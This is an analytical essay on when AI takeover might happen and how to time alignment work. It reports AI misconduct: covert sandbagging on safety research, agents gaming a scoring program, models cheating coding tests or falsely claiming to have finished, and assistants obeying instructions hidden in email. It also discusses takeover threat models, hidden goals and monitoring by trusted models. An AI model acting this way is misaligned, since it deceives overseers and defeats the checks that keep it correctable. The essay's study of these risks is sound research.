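Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that institutions will limit AI's power for a long time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains the three stages they distinguish. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI so far as inventions.

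In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This leaves many points at which companies, regulators and users can intervene. It also means that many limits on an AI system are outside the system. They think this would remain true even of AI that improves itself. Improving its own design won't give an AI a bank's permission to move money or a hospital's permission to treat patients.

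They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* predicted the technology very accurately but was mostly wrong about even the direction of its social effects, as he has conceded. A concerned participant in the 2023 study also thought the sceptics' most interesting and helpful point was that integrating AI into the economy would cause a delay.

Binder thinks that slow adoption can postpone an industrial explosion but not prevent one. A delay of a few years hardly matters, he argues, when AGI itself might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars, because an employer can give them a task without redesigning the business. People have already taken up generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. Competition would also put pressure on any institution that held back. If one US state banned robots,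 a neighbouring state would get the factories, and the same would happen between countries.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, the resulting transformation could still be unlike any before it. Electricity took decades to spread, but it could never have run the institutions that adopted it, as AI might.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument supports a delay of decades rather than centuries. They reject a sudden takeoff, but they don't claim that progress will stop once AI is far more advanced than it is today. They write "We do not know" about what comes after that, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers.

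Their argument is also weaker for AI that a company uses only internally. A model that does research for its own developer needs no customers or licences, and Christiano's scenario begins with one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an AI that escaped human control inside a company would still have to get money, machines and authority from institutions outside the company, which could refuse, but only if they noticed what was happening.

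### Responding to warnings

Several sceptics expected people to notice. James thought that if testers found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, people would step up alignment work and strengthen the guardrails. Some concerned participants partly agreed. One, under the pseudonym Zoe, estimated a 10% chance that by 2030 a leading model would demonstrate that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. If that happened, Zoe's estimate of existential catastrophe would fall from 21% to 18%, because finding the problem so early could be good news. But another concerned participant would have raised a 35% estimate to 45% if testers found a self-copying AI, because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer.

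Governments can act quickly. Binder recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it within days because of its strong hacking abilities. The controls were temporary, and by mid-November 2026 Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. The episode shows that officials will respond to an obvious ability with an obvious misuse, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an AI that appeared helpful and made its owners rich.

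People may also look for the wrong danger. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many observers expected AI to manipulate elections, which hasn't happened, while most didn't foresee that flattering chatbots would reinforce some users' delusions. They conclude that societies should build resilience, meaning the ability to adapt quickly to harms nobody predicted. That is good advice for harms people can recover from, but a takeover would remove the ability to recover, so societies would have to adapt before it was complete.

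A useful warning has to be clear and frightening enough to change policy, but not so severe that nobody can act on it afterwards. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would try not to give such a warning, and a company that found troubling behaviour might correct it without fixing the cause, then carry on. A gap of centuries before takeover would require people to respond well repeatedly, including long after everyone who remembered the original scare had died.

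### AI that does not seek power

Capable AI may not try to take over. Many sceptics in the 2023 study accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no compelling reason to think such goals were much more likely than harmless ones. A superintelligence might care only about mathematics and ignore people. One sceptic observed that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Another put the chance that a superintelligence would want humanity extinct at 15%, and suspected that other sceptics would consider this high.

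The sceptics also argued that deception and violence have drawbacks. Keeping up a lie takes resources and complicates a system's behaviour, so a deceptive AI might perform worse than an honest one and be outcompeted by it. One sceptic gave the example of AI players of the video game *Mario* that stand still because this is the easiest way to satisfy a badly written objective, which makes them useless rather than ambitious. Finally, the sceptics argued that systems that learn from human writing may pick up human values along with knowledge.

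These are good reasons to doubt that any particular AI will seek power, but they are less reassuring about every AI built over several centuries. If developers produced twenty new systems a year that were able to take over, keeping the annual hazard at 0.2% would require each to have at most about a one in 10,000 chance of trying and succeeding. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Stella argued that somebody will eventually give a very capable system a goal with no natural limit. Safe systems built earlier would help only if they could stop that system, and the restrictions that make them safe might prevent this.

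Stella also supplied one of the best arguments on the other side. If progress is gradual, no single AI will be much cleverer than the rest. An AI that tried to break into military computers would face many others that were nearly as capable and had an interest in stopping it. AI systems with different interests might uphold existing laws and economic arrangements because each would benefit from stability. This could keep the hazard low for a long time, although the arrangements they uphold might gradually stop including people.

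In 2023 sceptics could fairly say that nobody had demonstrated power-seeking in real systems, but related evidence has since appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported on 12 November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, and he describes the underperformance as covert in the link to his fuller account. Covert underperformance is some evidence against the hope that human data and careful training reliably produce cooperative AI. It isn't evidence of a desire for power, and a model could hold back for many reasons. But it matters because many plans for keeping AI under control depend on AI doing much of the safety research.

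### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. If AI can replace people in those roles, institutions could slowly stop serving them. The process might go like this:

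1. Companies and governments use AI instead of people wherever it is cheaper or better. Those that hold back lose business or influence to those that don't.
2. Human work loses value. Wages become a small part of national income, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI-run companies.
3. Governments need their citizens less. Machines can staff the offices and the army, so strikes and protests have less effect.
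4. AI produces most of the news, art and companionship. Ideas spread because they suit this new environment, whether or not they are good for people.
5. Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might want to restrain the companies, but they get their information from AI, and their government can't function without the companies' money.
6. People can no longer change the direction of events, and eventually may not be able to secure even what they need to live.

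Binder describes the third step in more detail. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who get their money from oil can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in the same position. He compares citizens to horses, which worked in fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them.

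In this account, each AI may do just what its owner asks, so none has to be misaligned in the usual sense. It is still a takeover if AI systems end up in lasting control and people would have rejected that outcome if they could have decided on it as a whole.

People may be able to avoid this. They would start out owning the machines and making the laws. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests strong institutions can survive a source of income that doesn't depend on the public. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and defend the country, so it is only a partial test of the theory. If AI systems were really aligned, citizens could also ask them for warnings and for help in agreeing on limits. Binder stresses that the loss of power is not inevitable, since machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals.

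The pace of gradual disempowerment would depend on how quickly institutions replaced people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, it could take generations. Slow adoption would then slow the loss of control without preventing it, although it is usually a reason to expect people to keep control. A slow loss might also be harder to resist, because no single year would bring a change large enough to unite people against it.

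### An early point of no return

A takeover that takes a century to complete may become irreversible early on. Suppose the share of essential work that humans do falls by 3% each year, reaching a third after 36 years and a twentieth after about 98. Suppose also that a country can return to human labour only while people still do at least a third of the work, because below that too few have the skills. The point of no return then comes after 36 years, when people still hold many jobs and all the elected offices. An observer who waited until the human share was plainly negligible, at a twentieth, would be about sixty years too late. The numbers are invented, but a similar delay in recognising the point of no return is likely wherever dependence builds up faster than its effects become visible.

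Competition between countries could bring the point of no return even earlier. A country that wanted to reverse course would have to accept becoming poorer and weaker than its rivals. In Binder's automated economy, where output doubles every year, a country that fell two years behind would produce a quarter as much as its rival. Its voters could still legally switch the machines off, but doing so might mean giving up their security.

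The decisive moment could be even harder to see if a misaligned AI hid its goals. Suppose such a system became the main designer of later AI systems in the 2030s, and people trusted it. It might need decades to build the robots and power stations that would let it operate without human help, and if it expected to win, it would have little reason to hurry. The physical delays Kaveh describes would push back the takeover date, but they would give people extra time only if somebody discovered the problem and could still act.

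Plan A's long pause, during which AIs would hold the final say over nuclear weapons, could create a similar risk. If those AIs were less trustworthy than people believed, the mistake would become permanent on the day of the handover, even if the next century were peaceful.

The point of no return could come late. If AI remained a tool, or if people kept effective control of it and could stop using it without severe hardship, a takeover in 2450 might still be preventable in 2440. It might also be preventable then if AI systems stayed well aligned for centuries and dangerous ones appeared only later, provided people had not given up the means to stop them. In the sceptics' forecasts, 2450 is a date for visible displacement, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask when people would lose the ability to prevent it.

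## Is alignment work worth doing now if takeover is a century away?

If AI cannot take over before about 2126, and the point of no return comes only shortly before then, a person who cares about the outcome could reasonably leave alignment to later generations. Several well-informed people have recommended roughly that.

### The case for waiting

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that people may colonise Mars one day and pollution may then kill some of them, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later. According to Fortune (2016), he didn't object to others forming committees to study killer robots but didn't want to sit on one.

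Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His stated reason was that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away and he didn't know how to work on it productively, not that it was absurdly unlikely. He also thought that human-level AI would need very different algorithms from those of 2015. Researchers invented the Transformer two years later, so safeguards tailored to the neural networks Ng was building would have been made for the wrong design.

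Robin Hanson argues for waiting at more length in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers gradually improving their products. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but shareholders and governments already guard against coups by humans. Hanson thinks people have usually controlled technologies by knowing in detail how they perform concrete tasks, and nobody knows this about AI that doesn't exist yet. Money invested today would also pay for far more analysis later. If savings double every 25 years after inflation, a fund would be 16 times larger after a century.

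This argument depends on progress being smooth. Hanson accepts that early work would make more sense if one system could suddenly leap ahead of all the others, but he thinks such a leap would be very unlike past innovation. In an online discussion with the cryptographer Wei Dai, he also said a few people should work on any problem that will eventually matter, so that they can warn everyone else when it gets close. Hanson and Ng therefore object to a large effort now but would tolerate a small one.

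### Leaving the research to AI

A newer reason to wait than Ng's and Hanson's is that AI may soon do much of the research itself, more cheaply than people can.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent tried again.

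The score was the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

(trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The program combined three to five public tests into an overall score, which was zero unless the agent improved the result on every test. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitor barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

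Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

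The contest favoured the agents because the humans could not test or revise their ideas, and each winning agent method was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. But a smaller trial was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the comparison covered only the same ten failures.

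Anthropic reports that, in an earlier experiment, AI agents studied how to train a strong model with a weaker one supervising, and closed almost the whole performance gap for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds alignment back. If AI removes this shortage, an hour of human work today may add little to what machines will later do in a few minutes.

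That is a good reason to postpone some work, but only where progress is easy to measure. The agents needed somebody to choose the failures and build the tests, and when they optimised for a single test, the result didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no tests. Other failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these attempts, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide them.

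AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. The researchers' preferences may themselves be wrong, and only later results could show that.

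Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that handing over the whole field is riskier still. Automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing it is trying to deceive anyone. Somebody has to decide what a test result implies about behaviour outside the test, and human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

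AIs that do alignment research may make the same mistakes if they share the same training. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the errors always occur together because the studies share an assumption, the chance is still 20%. So before people can safely leave alignment to AI, they need ways to check research they could not have done themselves. They won't get these methods just by waiting for better AI, and developing them may take a long time.

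### How long the work might take

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) replies to Ng that the right time to start depends on both the date of the harm and the time needed to prepare. If astronomers discovered in 2019 that an asteroid would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody would know how long it would take. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong Mars comparison. Companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so in his view the situation is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe, drink or eat there.

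Russell is right that distance alone doesn't justify waiting, but his asteroid analogy leaves out the main difficulty Ng raises. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, and the physics of deflecting it won't change before it arrives, but alignment researchers have to prepare for a machine whose design they don't know. Russell's own article is an example of the problem, since it concentrates on machines that pursue a fixed objective written down by humans. Developers of today's language models mostly don't write down objectives that way, though some of the worry also applies to systems they train to maximise a reward.

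His rule about preparation time holds despite this objection. If alignment takes 20 years and the danger arrives in 2126, people can wait until 2106 to start. But if there is a 10% chance that alignment takes a century, waiting until 2106 leaves at least a 10% chance of not being ready.

In the discussion below his post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Dai says that the safest approaches seem to require answers to hard philosophical problems, and that finding them might take a century even if people start now. He thinks starting only after a clear ten-year warning would be "pretty hopeless". Hanson replies that solving problems depends mostly on total resources rather than time. He doubts that the philosophy will help much, and expects researchers to make good progress once they can examine the real systems.

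One reader in the same discussion, drawing on experience in software development, suggested that output grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, 100 people working for a century would achieve five times as much as 10,000 people working for ten years, with a tenth of the labour. The reader added that many small teams, each looking for the same breakthrough, could succeed in proportion to their number. Nobody knows which case alignment resembles. The history of science gives Dai some support, because mistaken assumptions can last a long time. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to abandon it.

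Dai's post itself answers Hanson's claim that a sudden takeover by a single AI was still the main reason for concern. Dai gives four other reasons for urgency, and calls them disjunctive because any one of them might be enough:

1. Property rights may not protect people from AIs that are far more capable than they are, even if many AIs share power.
2. Aligning an AI makes it more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs are not aligned, aligned ones may never become competitive with them.
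3. AIs' share of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by human ones, which leaves people little time to solve alignment.
4. Superintelligence may follow soon after alignment has become obviously difficult, and could change what people believe and value. Without an equally capable and aligned AI to protect them, people might keep their property but lose their own judgement.

These are persuasive reasons not to leave alignment until human-level AI exists. If such AI arrives in 2110, they suggest that solutions must be ready by 2110 rather than 2126. They don't show that anybody needs to start in 2026. That conclusion also requires Dai's claim that philosophical progress is slow. But on the late-takeover view, human-level AI may be only years away, and all four reasons apply now.

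Hanson's advice to wait for signs of danger has a similar weakness. Dai asks which sign would leave enough time, and there is no agreed answer. Some would say that METR's findings about faster research at Anthropic are already such a sign. Anyone who plans to wait should at least write down beforehand what would change their mind.

### Work that is useful already

Some alignment work is useful long before anyone needs to worry about takeover. An assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email can give away its owner's private data today. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Fixing these behaviors helps programmers now, and could also help later if AI does safety research, where a false claim to have finished might be much more harmful.

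Work on existing systems also provides the practical detail that Hanson says is needed, and some of it remains useful for later systems. In 2017 Christiano and others tested training on human feedback with simulated robots and simple video games. That work was useful even though nobody knew then what advanced AI would look like, and the method is now standard for chatbots.

However, companies already have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy their customers, so an extra researcher may only do what someone else would have done anyway. Companies have less reason to look for faults that customers don't notice, such as a model that is helpful in every ordinary task but would behave differently if it had more power. Present benefits are therefore a good argument for alignment work in general, but they give the least support to research on these hidden faults, which is the research that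 matters most for takeover.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

Much of this disagreement comes from treating alignment work as one activity. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) separates it into kinds and compares how much an hour of each is worth at different times.

The main argument for doing the work later is what Ord calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats less clearly than near ones. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another risk was greater, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Someone who starts closer to the threat would know more about what to work on.

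Three kinds of work are worth more if people do them early:

- **Setting direction.** A movement that trains hundreds of specialists for the wrong risk wastes more effort the longer it continues, so finding the mistake early saves more.
- **Self-improvement.** A student who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50. Organisations likewise benefit for longer from an early gain in efficiency or political influence, or from a lower risk of collapse.
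- **Growth.** People who join a field can bring in others. Ord thinks an hour of early movement building might produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast could dilute a movement's values or make it fall apart.

He also considers serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. This favours starting early, but he is less sure of this effect than of the others. The business examples he knows of suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

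Ord guesses that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now as later. These are only his judgements of what is plausible, made when a survey of AI experts put the median date for human-level AI at 2040. If takeover is a century away, specific research would be even harder to target.

The effect of growth is easier to see with numbers. Imagine a field of 100 researchers that doubles every five years until it reaches 10,000, the most that society will support. It gets there after about 33 years. Now suppose that growth starts ten years late, and that the field stays at 100 people in the meantime. The total work done before the danger arrives, in researcher-years, would be:

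| | Danger in 30 years | Danger in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth starts now | 45,000 | 739,000 |
| Growth starts in ten years | 12,000 | 640,000 |
| Share of the work lost | 74% | 13% |

A ten-year delay to alignment work would do fairly little harm if takeover is a century away, but if takeover is thirty years away, it would eliminate three-quarters of all the work the field would have done.

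On the same numbers, recruiting can beat research. One extra member today, who attracts newcomers at the same rate as everyone else, brings the field to full size 26 days sooner. That adds about 700 researcher-years by 2126, whereas a forty-year research career adds 40. But 700 researcher-years is about 0.1% of the field's total for the century, and later contributions to a large field are usually worth less than earlier ones.

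How long a field takes to grow also depends on how many people it starts with. A field that shrank to one person would take 66 years to reach 10,000 at the same rate. A frightened government could hire faster than that by drawing people from neighbouring fields, but it would still need experienced people to teach them. This supports keeping at least the small group that Hanson would accept. It also weakens his argument about saving resources, because people can invest money for a century but can't save a researcher's working years for later. Dai expects that once the danger is obvious, money will be plentiful but skilled researchers will still be scarce.

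Ord allows for some specific research early on. People may need it to find out whether a risk is real, to earn the respect of other academics, or to sustain a movement that would otherwise have only abstract ideas. In each case, the research is valuable mainly because it improves what people do later. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord addresses the separate problem of how to divide effort when nobody knows whether the date is early or late.

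### How much a safer century is worth

Even well-timed alignment work has to be worth the resources it takes. Advocates often say that preventing an existential catastrophe has astronomical value because it saves every future generation. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad shows that this doesn't follow if the danger never goes away.

He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*. Each century also carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

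*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries.

Now suppose that some project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Humanity would then have this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

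*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The size of the risk doesn't change what the project is worth. A higher risk gives the project more danger to remove, but it shortens the future that the project saves by the same factor. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and a project that affects only this century can't be worth more than one century.

Such work can still have value under this result. A century with eight billion people alive throughout contains 800 billion years of life, so cutting the century's risk by a millionth of its size would be worth 800,000 years of life. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that the value is astronomical, and his own example is a cut of one trillionth, which would be worth less than one year of life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good than that.

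A late date changes the simple result very little. If today's work reduces the risk in the next century instead of this one, the gain is (1 − *r*)*fv*, because the work is wasted if humanity dies out first. With *r* at 20%, the work keeps four-fifths of its value. This calculation gives future centuries the same weight as the present one, and a positive discount rate would lower the value. The model also treats every catastrophe as extinction, so it can't measure how bad a takeover would be if people survived.

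### If alignment stays solved

The calculation changes a great deal if researchers have to solve alignment only once. Suppose a solution removes a fraction *f* of the risk in every century, so that *r* becomes (1 − *f*)*r* for good. Putting the lower risk into the formula for the value of the future and subtracting the old value gives a gain of

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*

If humanity has a 20% risk of ending each century, and half of that risk comes from AI, its expected future is four centuries. Removing the AI risk for one century adds half a century. Removing it permanently adds five centuries, for a total of nine. If AI instead accounts for nine-tenths of the risk, removing it permanently adds 45 centuries, because the other risks, which then determine how long humanity lasts, total only 2% a century.

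Thorstad also considers a "time of perils", in which risk stays high for a limited number of centuries and then drops to a low level. He published a later version of the argument as *High risk, low reward*. With a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the following number of centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
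|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The simple model gives 0.1 in every case. To explain why the length of the danger matters so much, Thorstad imagines a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, she should put a lot of effort into surviving, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

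In 2023 the sceptics forecast a short dangerous period that comes late, with the risk of serious harm from AI peaking at 12% in the twenty-second century and then falling to about 2.7% a century. If all that harm meant extinction, which it doesn't, cutting the twenty-second century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.4 of a century, compared with 0.09 under the simple model. So even people who expect the danger late could value preventing it several times more than that model implies.

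Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Thorstad isn't convinced that risk will fall because humanity grows wiser, richer societies spend more on safety, or people settle other planets. But he leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. His doubts therefore don't settle the case that matters most for alignment work, in which aligned AI also helps people prevent pandemics and wars. Lowering those risks would make a permanent solution more valuable.

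Whether alignment would stay solved is uncertain. Methods that work would not disappear, and aligned systems could help to align their successors, but each new generation of AI might need new work. If developers released a generation every two years and each had a 1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, the risk over a century would be about 39%. To keep that risk to 1%, the chance for each generation would have to be about 0.02%.

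A permanent solution would be enormously valuable, but in this model it would be worth as much in 2120 as in 2040 if AI could not take over until 2126. Starting early helps only if it makes a solution more likely to be ready in time, for example by giving researchers longer to find their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment lacks safe ways to learn from error, because people might discover a serious mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. If takeover is a century away, people who do alignment research in the meantime will have decades to make survivable mistakes on weaker systems.

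## How should alignment work be divided between early and late dates?

In Ord's forecast, AI able to take over could arrive within three years or more than a hundred years from now, with a median date of 2038. People who share this forecast have to choose this year's alignment work without knowing the actual date. If they plan only for 2038, they will be unprepared for an earlier date and may pass up slower projects that would produce results by a later one.

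### Probability times leverage

One way to compare dates is to multiply the probability of each by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if that date turns out to be right. A date that is half as likely as another still deserves more effort if its leverage is more than twice as high.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses this method to compare AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that. It assumes that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to within a factor of ten, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, which makes an extra researcher-year worth ten times as much in the smaller field. If AI arrives early, other people have less time to join the field, so each contribution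 counts for more.

His formula for the value of work on the early date, relative to the late one, is

(early probability ÷ late probability) × (early relevance ÷ late relevance) × (late total work ÷ early total work)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. By their median answers, the early date was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, and work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, a factor that allows for Ord's point about nearsightedness. They also expected the late problem to receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so extra work was about three times as valuable when aimed at the early date, even though they thought that date much less likely.

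The answer reverses if today's work attracts future workers. In a second model, both fields grow exponentially, and a 1% boost to either lasts until people need the solution. The amount of work already done on each problem then matters, rather than the time left for others to join. The researchers' median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on the late problem as on the early one. The value of early work relative to late work is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable.

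Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs were also uncertain. Estimates of the ratio of total work ran from 1.4 to 30, which alone would move the first result from about 0.5 to about 10. He also left out AI arriving more than seventy years away, reasoning that current work probably matters less in that case. That seems right for direct research but is less obvious for recruitment, whose benefits can keep growing.

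### What changes with the date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. People who prioritise the earliest date usually argue that it is more neglected, because governments and newcomers would have little time to get involved. They also argue that takeover is more likely if AI comes soon, which leaves more risk to remove. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor it, and this works less well when abilities rise quickly.

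Early AI may be safer than later AI, because it would probably still learn from human writing. Later developers might instead train AI from scratch to win strategy games, and such a system could be much harder to align. MacAskill and Taylor find this the most convincing objection, but still expect less risk at later dates.

If AI takeover comes later, people also have more time to gather resources and understand the problem. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and between about six and 55 times as large in 2045. Slower progress might also leave a long period in which people could hire thousands of controlled AIs as researchers. But governments and other funders would also have become more active, and might solve the problem without the community's help.

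MacAskill and Taylor also consider how good the future would be if AI did not take over, which most discussions leave out. The benefit of preventing takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of that future, so alignment work achieves much less if a dictator or an engineered pandemic then ruins it. They estimate that this future is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes automated in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden advance in 2027 could let a handful of people seize nearly all power. They also estimate that it is worth 55–90% more with automation in 2035 than in 2045, when they think an authoritarian government, particularly China's, is more likely to lead.

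These percentages are rough. MacAskill's values are only about a fifth to a third of Taylor's, although the ratios between dates are similar. They also say that on another day they might have rated the earliest date highest. Even if the percentages are right, a 50% difference is small compared with the tenfold difference in total work that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected, so it would usually settle a decision only when the options were already close.

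Leverage also depends on what a person can offer. The note suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on early dates, because there would be no time to train replacements. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, since tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year. But organisations that will matter in 2035 need funding well before then, so funders shouldn't wait to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found that spending strategies that do well in many possible worlds also support a higher rate of spending.

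### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers for a person who thinks that AI able to take over will probably come after 2060. She can spend a year either fixing faults in current training methods or training new researchers. "Risk removed" is how much her year of work would lower the chance of takeover, in millionths, if that date were right.

| | By 2030 | 2031–2060 | After 2060 | Total |
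|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Value of the future without takeover | 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | |
| Risk removed by fixing current methods | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | |
| Expected good from fixing current methods | 0.80 | 1.26 | 0.27 | 2.33 |
| Risk removed by training researchers | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | |
| Expected good from training researchers | 0.05 | 1.68 | 2.16 | 3.89 |

The expected good that work does through each date is the probability of that date times the value of the future times the risk removed. She thinks the late date is six times as likely, so work does more good through the early date only if its leverage there, meaning the value of the future times the risk removed, is more than six times as high. For fixing current methods, the leverage is almost 18 times as high, so this work does three times as much expected good through the early date.

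She should still train researchers, because that project has the higher total. Leverage depends on both the kind of work and the date, so she has to add up what each project would achieve across all the dates. If she moved probability from the late date to the early one, the two totals would be equal when the early date reached about 25%. Above that, she should fix current methods instead.

A whole field shouldn't follow her example, because each person adds less as more people do the same work. Once there are enough trainers, the next person might do more good by working on current methods.

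*Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog of the funder Coefficient Giving, applies similar arithmetic to a career. A student is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. The post puts 15% of the importance of all future decisions about AI before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. She would miss the first 15% while studying but gain 40% of the next 45%, or 18%, so the degree is just worth taking.

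The post then counts a year of her work before 2029 as three times as effective as one in 2029–2036, and a year after 2036 as a third as effective. The four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. With these shares, the degree loses her 44% and gains her about 17%. The post warns that the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. But the original decision was so close that a multiplier of 1.2 on the early years would have reversed it.

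### Which work suits which date

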